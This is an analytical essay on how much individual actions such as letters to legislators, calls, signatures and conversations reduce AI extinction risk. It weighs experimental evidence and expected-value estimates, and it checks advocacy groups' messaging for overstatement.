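Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran one of these experiments with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly assigned 120 legislators to two groups and used the coalition's email software to direct supporters' messages to one group (Magee, *Experiments in Advocacy*, 2020). Those legislators received only about three emails each, but Bergan reported in *Seeking Policy Impact?* (2023) that the emails raised support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points.

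*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014) tested whether phone calls from constituents affected Michigan legislators' support for a 2011 bill to make schools adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm rang constituents, read them a short description of the bill and connected those who were willing to their legislator. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each targeted legislator over two weeks, and none to a control group. Being targeted made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Among targeted legislators, the number of calls made no detectable difference. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls may be enough.

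These are large effects for a few minutes of each caller's time, but the estimates are imprecise. If Bergan put half of the 120 New Hampshire legislators in each group, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 9 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 40 points. Small experiments that find a clear effect also tend to overestimate it, because a result is more likely to pass the statistical test when chance has inflated it.

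Both experiments also concerned issues that may have been easier to influence than AI. Bullying got little media coverage, the parties had not taken firm positions on it, and the alliance behind the bill did little other campaigning. Bergan expects smaller effects on more publicised and polarising issues.

Even taken at face value, the results imply that contacting a single legislator probably will not change that legislator's vote. If contact raises support by 12 to 20 points, roughly 80–88% of the legislators contacted would have voted the same way without it.

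Changing a vote may not change the law either. In 2006 the New Hampshire House passed a ban on smoking in restaurants and bars by 189 votes to 156, but the Senate defeated it by one vote, according to The Dartmouth's *N.H. smoking ban fails by single vote* (2006). The ban was probably one of the bills in Bergan's experiment. Seventeen representatives would have had to switch sides to reverse the House result, so an email that persuaded only one of them would not have changed the outcome, but one that persuaded a senator might have.

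### What legislators take from a message

A letter may work by telling a legislator something about the district. In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion than legislators who weren't sent the results. This shows that legislators respond to good information about what their constituents want, but not that they respond to whoever writes to them. Survey results can also lower support for a bill as easily as raise it.

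Legislators do not always want to know their constituents' opinions. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 US legislators to look up these opinions online. Only 11% did so in the first of two experiments and 2.3% in the second, and those who looked were no more accurate about their constituents afterwards. The New Mexico results may have had more effect because legislators did not have to look for them and because they concerned an upcoming decision.

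A letter may be least persuasive to the policymakers who disagree with it. Bergan describes surveys in which policymakers rated the writer of an imaginary letter as less knowledgeable if the writer disagreed with them. Citing a supporting study in the letter reduced this effect.

Lobbyists did no better in four experiments reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023). None of the lobbyists had a statistically significant effect. In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed legislators in their offices about randomly chosen bills. Those legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills, compared with 16.3% in the control group. Other legislators got the same information from a nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff and cosponsored 26.7%, though the staffer's effect was about 4 points after adjusting for which bills each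 group happened to get. In the other three experiments, advocates for colleges emailed legislators about education funding and asked for supportive tweets, which hardly any of them posted.

These results don't contradict Bergan's, because the lobbyists supplied facts about policy, not evidence that voters cared, and the researchers counted cosponsorships and tweets instead of votes. Camp and colleagues also mention an experiment by Yan in which an interest group employee's calls had no effect on state legislators, but there was some evidence that constituents' calls did. An ordinary voter may therefore have an advantage that a better-informed professional lacks.

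### Why Congress may be different

A New Hampshire state representative has about 3,000 constituents, so three emails are one per thousand constituents. A member of the US House has about 780,000 constituents and would have to receive 780 emails to match that rate.

Those emails would also compete with far more mail. *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication* reports that the average House office received about 65,000 emails in 2020, or 1,250 a week. In early 2025, calls to the Senate rose from the usual 40 a minute to as many as 1,600, and many callers reached only voicemail, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Keep calling and emailing Congress, but they may not respond* (2025). If a call works because it is unusual, it should lose most of its effect when an office receives hundreds of them.

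In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo (2025) told Congress that only about one in seven Americans contacts their member of Congress in a given year, yet this already overwhelms the staff. Most of them use digital methods such as email and online petition forms, which staff may take less seriously because they require little effort.

Some evidence suggests that contacting politicians does influence them. Interviews with more than 80 House members and senior staff, described in The Monkey Cage's *How Constituent Contact Matters in the U.S. Congress* (2013), suggested that letters, emails and calls shape how members see their districts and so how they behave. In a survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, senior staff said that individually written messages influence them more than lobbyists do. But people who work for elected politicians have an obvious reason to say that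 they listen to voters.

Experiments on national legislatures are less encouraging. Magee describes one in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior policymakers were available three to four times more often when they knew that the attendees had donated to campaigns. *Can citizen pressure influence politicians' communication about climate change?* (2020) analysed 18,776 tweets by 335 Canadian members of parliament and found that emails from constituents produced no overall increase in tweets supporting climate action. It found some evidence of an increase among members of the governing Liberal Party, but concluded, partly from interviews with political staff, that campaign emails are only marginally effective. Tweets are a poor substitute for votes, but no experiment seems to have tested whether constituents' messages change votes in Congress.

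### How many messages change an outcome

In the absence of such an experiment, Michael Dickens, in *Writing Your Representatives*, built a model from the two state experiments. It can be written as

chance that one message changes an outcome = (points of support gained per message ÷ number of legislators) × chance that a one-point shift in the vote changes the outcome

Dickens reduced the effects found in the experiments to be cautious, and used congressional records to estimate how often a small shift would reverse a result. (The written summary of the model multiplies by the number of legislators, but one changed vote counts for less in a larger legislature, and only division gives results of the published size.)

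In Michigan, 22 calls to a legislator raised the chance of a favorable vote by about 12 percentage points, or 0.55 points per call. Averaged over all 148 legislators, that is 0.0037 points of the total vote per call. If a one-point shift in the total vote changes 1.6% of outcomes, one call has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of changing the outcome, which is Dickens's median estimate for Michigan.

| | Michigan legislature | US Congress |
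|---|---|---|
| Messages per changed outcome (median) | 17,000 | 2.2 million |
| 90% range | 6,200 to 130,000 | 810,000 to 17 million |
| Cost of the writers' time (median) | $440,000 | $58 million |
| 90% range | $31,000 to $3.8 million | $4 million to $500 million |

The upper end of each range for messages is about 21 times the lower end, and the ranges cover only the uncertainty that Dickens put into the model. The figure for Congress is weaker than the state figure, since it comes from scaling up the state estimate by population and then doubling it because Congress gets more attention. The scaling is also hard to reproduce, because the US has about 34 times as many people as Michigan, which gives a factor of 68 after doubling, but the two medians differ by a factor of about 130. With a factor of 68, the estimate for Congress would be about 1.2 million messages.

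The model also treats all messages as equally effective, although in the Michigan experiment 65 calls did no better than 22. If the first call to each legislator had the whole effect, it would have roughly a 1 in 770 chance of changing the outcome, and later calls would have almost none. The 1 in 17,000 figure is an average over the first 22 calls. Callers seldom know how many others have called, so the average may be a reasonable guess for them, but it would be far too high for someone joining a large campaign. Dickens also warns that the model applies only to campaigns of ordinary size, and that nobody could secure a law simply by arranging 2.2 million letters.

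### One letter in microdooms

Dickens does not estimate how much a bill would reduce the risk from AI. Suppose that a federal bill would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, which is 10,000 microdooms. One letter to Congress then averts

10,000 / 2,200,000 ≈ 0.0045 microdooms

This is a 1 in 220 million chance of preventing extinction, or about 36 lives saved in expectation. Over Dickens's 90% range, the chance runs from about 1 in 1.7 billion to 1 in 83 million.

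Signing a prewritten letter takes about two minutes, and Dickens estimates that writing one's own takes about ten times as long. At that rate, a person can write three letters in an hour, which averts about 0.014 microdooms. An AI safety career that averts 16 microdooms over 80,000 working hours averts 0.0002 per hour, about a seventieth as much.

| Reduction in risk from the bill | Microdooms per letter | Lives saved per letter | Microdooms per hour |
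|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.0045 | 36 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 points | 0.00045 | 3.6 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 points | 0.000045 | 0.36 | 0.00014 |

An hour of writing letters can be a very good use of time, but the first row doesn't imply that researchers should give up research to write letters all day. Each American has one representative and two senators, so the first hour covers the obvious recipients, and a second letter to the same office probably adds much less than the first.

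The first row also assumes an exceptionally effective bill, one that lowers the risk by one percentage point. That is almost as much as doubling the whole AI safety workforce would lower it in the 2023 career model. Dickens had in mind a federal version of California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. If such a law lowered the risk by less than about 0.015 points, an hour of writing letters would reduce it less than an hour of work in an AI safety career.

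All of this assumes that the bill reduces the risk and that Congress will vote on it. If there is a 40% chance that the bill would instead raise the risk by the same amount, the estimate falls by four fifths. Saving 36 lives with 20 minutes of work is also 12 times what Lewis estimated for a doctor's whole career. A result this surprising, based on such rough inputs, deserves the heavy discount that GiveWell recommends.

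### Letters about AI in Britain

The best figures on letters about AI come from ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. Its founder, Andrea (2026), reports that more than 30,000 people have used its online tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers in the UK and the US.

lgonza of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group, co-wrote an assessment of what ControlAI achieved in the UK. By 5 May 2026, after 16 months, 125 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies had signed a statement that recognised the risk of extinction from AI and called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Supporters had sent over 10,000 emails, which led to 5 to 10 of the signatures, according to the assessment.

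The emails brought in one signatory for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent. About three full-time advisers recruited most of the other signatories, mainly by briefing politicians individually. They held more than 160 meetings, and about half of the politicians they briefed who had not already supported the campaign then signed.

The assessors are not independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and whose founders and members include some of ControlAI's staff. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The assessors disclose all this. The assessment had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 5 to 10 would have signed anyway.

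Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the emails achieved much less than the briefings, but they also took much less time. Three advisers working 150 hours a month for 16 months spent about 7,200 hours, or roughly 60 hours for each of the other 115 to 120 signatories. If every email took two minutes, the supporters spent about 330 hours, or 33 to 67 hours per signatory. If each took 20 minutes, they spent ten times as long per signatory, far more than the advisers did. Neither calculation includes the work of ControlAI's other staff, who helped make both the emails and the briefings possible.

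A signature on a statement is an intermediate result. The House of Lords then held two debates, and in March 2026 MPs proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not considered it when the assessment was published. Ministers have more say over what becomes law. In a little over a year, they had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

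### A letter campaign that ended in a law

The assessors compare ControlAI with eight earlier campaigns, including the Big Ask, which the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005. The Big Ask got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs in favour of a law to cut carbon emissions, and 412 MPs (64% of the total) signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

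If no such law would have passed without the letters, the average writer's share is 1/200,000 of a law. If the letters raised its chances by ten percentage points, each writer raised them by an average of 1 in 2 million, close to Dickens's estimate for a letter to Congress. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. The campaign also had a coalition of over 100 organisations, 10 to 20 staff working on parliament, and the singer Thom Yorke at its launch. Most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, while few had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began.

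The Big Ask was also unusually successful. The assessors chose well-known campaigns that had done fairly well, and even their results varied. In 2023, supporters of Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote sent 10,315 emails to election candidates, about as many as ControlAI's supporters sent, but the assessors don't credit that campaign with any law. The Big Ask therefore supports the collective reading, but gives little idea of what one more letter would have added.

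### Did constituents move an AI bill in 2026?

5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* asks Americans to phone Congress, and the same website has a campaign for a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, but there seems to be no public evidence that the calls changed any votes. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one about electricity costs.

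The states were more active. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump had warned them not to. State legislators may therefore be better people to write to. By Dickens's median estimates, a letter to a legislature like Michigan's is about 130 times as likely to change an outcome as a letter to Congress, so it does more good unless the federal law would reduce the risk by over 130 times as much as the state law would.

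But state politicians hear from others besides their constituents. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored a bill on the most advanced AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the bill died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable". Fiefia later unseated a state senator, so sponsoring the bill evidently did not end his career. If the letter killed the bill, it did so because of who sent it, and a hundred letters from voters might not have outweighed it.

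### Signatures

Who signs an open letter can matter more than how many people sign it. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter's authority came from the signatories' jobs, so few other people could have signed in their place.

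In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In November, Amodei proposed legislation in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The timing and the similar titles suggest that the employees may have influenced their employers. But the executives had seen the same advances in AI as their staff and might have spoken out anyway. The letter was also addressed to the government, but nobody seems to have traced a government decision to it.

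We can still estimate what one signature might have been worth. Suppose there was a 20% chance that some number of signatures between 1 and 2,200 would cause the executives to speak out, with each number equally likely to be the threshold. One more signature then had a 1 in 11,000 chance of causing them to do so. If their statements lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the signature averted about 0.09 microdooms, 20 times as much as the letter to Congress in the most favourable case above. These inputs are invented, and the employee may also have taken a risk at work that a voter writing to Congress does not take.

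Anyone can sign an ordinary petition, so one name is easier to replace, but it may still attract others. Magee describes an experiment with 400 petitions on Change.org, in which researchers varied the number of existing signatures visitors saw (5, 23, 41 or 59). Petitions that appeared more popular gained more new signatures, though the effect was modest. An early signature may therefore be worth slightly more than one, if the petition has any effect.

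### Conversations

Talking to people about AI can change their opinions, at least immediately afterwards. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He gave a short talk, spoke for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

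The mean answer rose by only 6 points, from about 51% to 57%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and a small number of switches moved the median from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. Newcomers changed their answers most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

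The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and only about half of the roughly 180 people there completed both surveys. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. The study had no control group and no later survey to show whether the change lasted, and the two people who ran the event also wrote the study. The audience's estimates may not have become more accurate, since they moved further from the surveyed AI researchers' median of 5%. However, the researchers were not told to assume that companies would be unimpeded.

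The study did not measure whether anyone later wrote a letter, gave money or changed their vote. Before the event, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to rise. Changing people's minds also does not always lead them to act. Magee describes a climate experiment with 101,451 people in which messages about threats to food or health made readers' opinions greener but reduced the number who signed a petition by 13–15%.

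Suppose that a conversation has a one in three chance of raising a friend's estimate of the risk, as the Harvard event did for its audience, and that one in seven of those persuaded then writes a letter to Congress that they wouldn't have written otherwise. Each conversation then leads to about 0.05 extra letters. With the one-point bill, that averts 0.0002 microdooms, or 1.7 lives in expectation. This estimate is probably generous, because most people are less practised than Soares and one in seven is the share of Americans who contact Congress about anything. But it leaves out other things a friend might do, such as changing careers or persuading someone else.

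Conversations are more likely to change policy if someone organises what happens next. In a randomised trial of 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, organisers tried to reduce sales of alcohol to young people. Over two and a half years, they held 1,518 one-to-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents, who spoke in public and pressed local institutions to act. Police, shops and event organisers changed their practices, and bars and shops became less willing to serve young people. The residents could approach these businesses directly, whereas people worried about AI usually have to go through a legislature first.

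## Whether messages to students and the public overstate

People tend to hear "can" as "probably will", so a message can mislead them even if every sentence in it is true. A fair test is therefore whether the message is true as its audience would naturally understand it. Nobody seems to have tested how people understand the main appeals about AI safety, so applying this test to them requires judgement.

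### Letters, calls and conversations

ControlAI, the group behind the British letters, makes the boldest claim. Its page *How You Can Help* points out that most politicians don't know AI could cause extinction, and says that every call, email and letter "changes that and makes a massive difference". Most readers would take this to mean their own message will probably achieve something important. Yet in the UK, ControlAI's supporters sent 1,000 to 2,000 emails for every politician who signed its statement as a result. The claim is closer to the truth for a politician who has never heard of the problem, since the first letter may well inform them, though later letters to the same office can't do that again.

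ControlAI also offers people with five minutes a week a "targeted micro-task optimized to make a big impact". That adds up to about 4.3 hours a year. Under the most generous assumption used earlier for letters to Congress, that a bill lowers the risk by a full percentage point, this much work averts about 0.06 microdooms, or a 1 in 16 million chance of preventing extinction. If the bill lowers the risk by only 0.01 points, the chance is about 1 in 1.6 billion. Either could be an excellent use of the time and still have a tiny effect.

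PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, tells readers of *Take action* that "Your actions matter more than you think." That is probably true for someone who believed a letter had no chance at all, but someone who had just read ControlAI's page was probably too optimistic. PauseAI also calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered", gaming slang for unfairly strong. The New Hampshire experiment gives that claim some support for state legislators, but the British figures don't.

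PauseAI tells people who are good at persuading others that "the most important thing you can do" is to convince one person in government to prepare for an AI summit and work towards a global pause. That may be true even if success is unlikely, because the claim only ranks the reader's options. But a reader would probably also infer a reasonable chance of success. ControlAI's full-time advisers needed about 60 hours to get each signature on a statement, and signing a statement is a much smaller commitment for a politician than working towards a pause. The effect of convincing one person also depends greatly on whether that person is a minister or a trainee.

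PauseAI has drafted a new page, *Get Involved*, that sorts actions by how long they take and says that "Small actions add up." But the effects of signatures may not add up if there are never enough of them to get a response from anyone in government.

5 Calls claims the least. It gives callers a script and asks those who reach voicemail to leave their full address "to ensure your call is tallied". One caller can expect little more than to be counted, so this is accurate. The campaign's "Needs your calls" label is less informative, because 11 other campaigns on the same page also have it. Callers can choose up to three of the script's six requests, which range from a ban on superintelligence to a new congressional committee, so a hundred calls may not produce a hundred requests for any one of them.

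Wiblin calls each person's effect "modest" and reserves "enormous" for the public as a whole. "Modest" seems right for the effect on friends' opinions but is too generous for the effect on whether a catastrophe happens, where even the favourable estimate for a letter was 1 in 220 million. Wiblin is less careful about social media, where he thinks bots are making the public look keener on an AI race than it is. He urges ordinary people to post their real views and adds, "Without you and people like you, it won't happen," which is false of nearly every individual, though true of the group as a whole.

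He does have a reason to think that small acts go further than they seem to, because opinions spread from person to person. If each convert persuades half a person on average, one successful conversation eventually produces 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or two converts. If each convert persuades 0.9 people, the total is ten. But when an opinion spreads that quickly, many of the ten would soon have heard it from somebody else, so the conversation adds fewer converts than the total suggests.

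### The call to action of *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas in March 2026. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks more than 40 experts what kind of world his child will live in. According to Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, the film ends by asking what we are going to do. The Reviews on Reels critic thought the film came closest to a call to action with the idea that people must hold those at the top accountable (*The AI Doc*, 2026). This is advice rather than a claim that people's efforts will work, though it assumes that people can follow it.

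The explicit claims are in the material that accompanies the film. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a page for people who have just watched the film, invites them to join a movement with the words "One voice is a statement. Millions of voices are a mandate." The first sentence claims very little for what one person can do, but the second overstates what millions can do. In the Pew survey, 63% of US adults, or roughly 170 million people, thought AI was advancing too quickly, and the government has not slowed it down. Their views become a mandate only if politicians expect them to vote accordingly.

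The same organisation's newsletter, *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday*, says that a better path is "going to take all of us". This is not literally true, because no treaty or law needs everyone's support. If it were, any one person could block that path by withholding support, as a single juror can block a verdict that must be unanimous.

Roher himself was more careful. In Creative Collaboration's *‘The AI Doc’ director* (2026), a repost of a Mashable interview, he said that truck drivers, teachers and politicians all have power in their lives, "some smaller than others". His example of a small power was phoning someone to talk about AI.

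### What people choosing a career hear

According to 80,000 Hours' *Why read this guide?*, a career lasts about 80,000 hours, so choosing one is "the most important decision you'll ever make". The length of a career is a good reason to expect the choice to matter a lot to the person making it, but how much it matters to the world depends on what the job achieves. Students also rarely choose all 80,000 hours at once. If the Pennsylvania student was right to expect only 3.6 useful years of safety research, a newcomer has about 7,200 useful hours, or 9% of the total.

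80,000 Hours says in its guide that "one person can make a difference", although it might take something a little unconventional. It bases this partly on people such as David Nalin, who clearly made a difference. A student would naturally conclude that they will probably make one too if they choose well. For AI safety, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that a career may be worth a great deal in expectation, and only if the student gets a job in the field and the work does more good than harm.

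Todd was more candid when he told Qureshi, "We can't guarantee this will go well". The summary of their conversation adds that a new graduate and a senior official have "wildly different leverage", a difference that few of the other messages mention. His phrase "doing my part" is also fairly safe, since people can do their part in something that fails or would have succeeded without them. It could still mislead someone who pictures a job divided into equal, necessary parts. The summary's claim that almost anyone can "help steer this transition" is less cautious, because steering suggests more control than most people will have.

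The table suggests wording that would bring each message closer to the evidence.

| Message | Natural reading | Reading the evidence supports | More accurate wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: every letter "makes a massive difference" | Likely-effect | Possibility, and expected-value if the letter supports a good policy | "Most letters change nothing, but they take only minutes and a few seem to win a politician over." |
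| PauseAI: convincing one official is "the most important thing you can do" | Likely-effect | Expected-value, for people with access or unusual skill | "Most attempts fail, but persuading a minister could matter more than anything else on this list." |
| 5 Calls: leave an address so that "your call is tallied" | Likely-effect, for the tally | The same | Add: "One call rarely changes a vote." |
| Wiblin: "each person has a modest effect" | Likely-effect | Likely-effect for some friends' opinions, collective for government policy | "You may change a friend's mind. Only a large number of people can change what a government does." |
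| Center for Humane Technology: "Millions of voices are a mandate" | Collective | Collective, if voters care enough | "Millions of people who vote on this issue could move a government." |
| 80,000 Hours: "one person can make a difference" | Likely-effect | Expected-value | "A few people have made an enormous difference. You probably won't, but the chance may be worth a career." |
| Todd, speaking to Qureshi: "doing my part" | Contribution | Contribution if the work helps, and often expected-value | "My part is small, and the outcome may not depend on it." |

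### "Nothing you do matters"

The fatalist's factual claim that "nothing you do matters" is as ambiguous as the hopeful one. It is almost always false if it means that a person has no chance of affecting the outcome, but true of nearly everyone if it means that the person will probably not change whether a catastrophe happens. The second sense may be why fatalism sounds realistic, since even the highest career estimate left a 99.97% chance of not changing that outcome.

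A person's efforts can have expected value even if they will almost certainly not change the outcome. This is probably true of a typical AI safety career, unless the work is as likely to do harm as good. It may not be true of a letter to an office that ignores its mail. Nobody can yet say whose work will turn out to have contributed to a good result.

To defend the much bigger claim that nothing we can do matters, a fatalist would have to show that even a determined government could not slow AI down. This is hard to believe when the necessary chips come from a handful of factories. Roher told Mashable that five years earlier he would have said of AI, "There's nothing we can do in the face of this." He says fatherhood changed his mind because it is irresponsible for a parent to be cynical, which may be a good reason to try but isn't evidence that trying works.

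Lowering the risk of a catastrophe from 99% to 98.9999% saves as many lives in expectation as lowering it from 10% to 9.9999%, yet some people are fatalistic because they think a catastrophe is nearly certain. Optimists can be fatalistic too, if they believe AI companies will solve the problem whatever anyone else does.

Overstatement can also lead to fatalism through a mistake in reasoning. Someone who believes that every letter makes a massive difference, and then sends ten with no result, may decide that letters are useless. But if each letter had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, all ten would fail about 99% of the time. Ten failures are therefore good evidence that the original belief was wrong, but almost no evidence against a 1 in 1,000 chance.

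A message can be hopeful about one kind of work and fatalistic about another. PauseAI advises newcomers to alignment research to consider campaigning instead, unless they are extremely skilled or have had a new insight. It says that without a pause, "there just isn't time" for them to become useful. Todd told Qureshi that people could enter many roles within a couple of months, though he mainly meant roles in operations, communications and policy. PauseAI is right if researchers need two years of training and AI takes over the research in 18 months. On the Pennsylvania student's assumptions, a newcomer still makes a small contribution, equivalent to 1.7 years of average work.

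### Pseudoinefficacy

A sense of futility may also come from thinking about the people one cannot help. *Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) is named for an illusion of ineffectiveness that makes people withhold help they could give. In the first experiment, 94 Swedish students each received 70 kronor and were invited to donate some of it to Save the Children. Students who read about one hungry child were willing to give 26.5 kronor on average, compared with 20.2 among those who read about two and knew that the money would go to only one.

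Later experiments measured "warm glow", the good feeling that people expect from helping. In an online study of 543 Americans, the average warm glow rating for helping one child was 54.9 out of 100. It fell to 50.8 when people also saw a child they could not help, and to 47.1 when they saw six such children. In another experiment, students expected to feel better about helping one child when no others were left out than about helping six while a seventh went without.

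Västfjäll and colleagues then replaced the pictures of children who went without help with other images. Neutral shapes had no clear effect, but unpleasant images, such as a shark, reduced the warm glow about as much as the children had. This suggests that people felt less good about helping because something else had made them feel bad, not because they thought their help would achieve less. Since an unrelated image can make helping seem less worthwhile, feeling that an action is futile is poor evidence that it is.

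The evidence has weaknesses. Most of the experiments measured expected feelings instead of donations, many of the groups had fewer than 50 people, and some results were barely statistically significant. Attempts to replicate the earlier studies that inspired the idea have also had mixed results. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, in a catalogue of replications, lists a failed 2024 replication of a study of donations to a starving girl. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports repeats of experiments in which people had preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Of five rounds with 4,799 participants in total, two showed a preference for saving a larger proportion and three showed the reverse.

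The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a donor in these experiments could certainly help one child, whereas an AI safety researcher has a very small chance of helping everybody and a very large chance of helping nobody. Someone who dismisses that small chance is rounding it down to zero, which is a different mistake from pseudoinefficacy. Pseudoinefficacy better describes someone who hears that a treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% and can think only of the remaining 9%. The treaty would save 80 million lives in expectation, even if nobody could remove the rest of the risk.

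*Pseudoinefficacy*, a page for general readers from Arithmetic of Compassion, recommends that people see their actions as part of a bigger picture, because together they can solve "truly enormous problems". This may be true, but it responds to a false belief about one person's help with a claim about what everyone can do together. A donor who feels that giving one meal is pointless would learn more from hearing that the meal will feed a child.

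### Whose job is it?

Another objection is that appeals to individuals put responsibility in the wrong place. Environmentalists made this argument first. In the mid-2000s the oil company BP popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint, with an online calculator for people to add up their own emissions. Critics replied that this drew attention away from the companies that sell fossil fuels and the governments that allow it. Emissions figures support the critics, since a person who gives up driving might save about two tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, while the world emits more than 50 billion.

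Devlin similarly writes that people can avoid generating pointless images or ignore the AI summaries in their browsers, but that this gives them no control over the AI in their workplaces and phones. In her institute's survey, 70% of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI. She still thinks people have power together, as voters, protesters and customers. Her examples include lawsuits over copyright, marches against data centres and tens of thousands of letters to MPs about private data. These show that people are pushing back, but not how often they succeed.

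Her appeal to consumer power fits badly with the survey, since people who can't avoid a product can't easily boycott it. One person's boycott would also achieve little. Cancelling a $20 monthly subscription to a company with $50 billion in annual revenue lowers that revenue by about 1 part in 200 million.

The objection combines a claim about blame with a claim about effectiveness. A woman whose neighbour starts a fire is not to blame for it, but she can still ring the fire brigade. Similarly, AI companies may be entirely responsible for a danger that voters can help to reduce. The climate argument applies most clearly to private consumption, but most appeals about AI safety don't ask people to change what they consume. 5 Calls, ControlAI and PauseAI want people to press the governments that critics say should act. Roher drew the same contrast when he told Mashable that helping with AI is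 "not as easy as, like, change your light bulbs".

Supporters of such appeals reply that public pressure is how people change powerful institutions. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology credits *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with strengthening the movement against nuclear weapons and helping President Reagan understand the stakes. In 1987 the US and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. Harris admits that the film did not solve the problem by itself, and the Soviet Union also had a new leader by then. In Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*, Roher cites a more recent case, OpenAI's withdrawal of its video app Sora after public criticism. The timing fits, but OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons.

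Both examples support, at most, the claim that people's efforts matter collectively. They don't show how much one viewer or critic added, and the people who made *The Day After* presumably had far more influence than any one of its millions of viewers.

The objection is right about one kind of inaccuracy. The Center for Humane Technology's newsletter says that a handful of companies are deciding how AI will shape the future, and then that it is "up to all of us" to choose. The first statement describes who has the power today, but the second makes it sound evenly shared. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) makes a related complaint that the film invites audiences to work everything out for themselves, which it calls "a very polite way to abdicate responsibility". It would be more accurate to tell viewers that a few companies and governments will make the decisions and that the public can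 try to influence them.

### Are students owed more precision?

If ControlAI's claim is badly exaggerated, someone who believes it and writes a letter loses up to about 20 minutes. A career lasts about 80,000 hours. A student who believes an exaggerated claim about careers could spend years training for jobs that are hard to get, instead of going into medicine or another field where they would have done more good.

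A misleading message to the public can waste more time in total than it seems to. If it persuades a million people to spend 20 minutes each on something useless, they lose about 333,000 hours, or a little more than four careers. But each person loses little, and none of them has to plan their life around the claim.

Students comparing careers also need different information from people deciding whether to write a letter, who mostly need to know whether it is worth a few minutes. Learning that AI safety work matters is not enough for a student, because teaching and medicine matter too. The comparison depends on the student's chance of getting in, what they would add to the people already there, and how likely the work is to do harm. Speakers can say something useful about the first two, since MATS publishes its acceptance rates and there are rough counts of the workforce.

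Precise figures can also mislead. A speaker who tells a lecture hall that each student has a 5.7% chance of getting into a fellowship, or that a career averts 16 microdooms, gives the strongest and weakest students the same number and makes a guess sound like a measurement. Giving a range and stating its weakest assumption would be more accurate than a slogan or a single number.

A career choice is also easier to reverse than "80,000 hours" suggests. Someone can try a short course or a nine-week fellowship, learn how they compare with others, and leave if it goes badly. Encouraging a student to take such a first step therefore requires less evidence than encouraging them to abandon a medical degree. Messages to the public should be as true as messages to students, but they can be as short as "your call will be counted".
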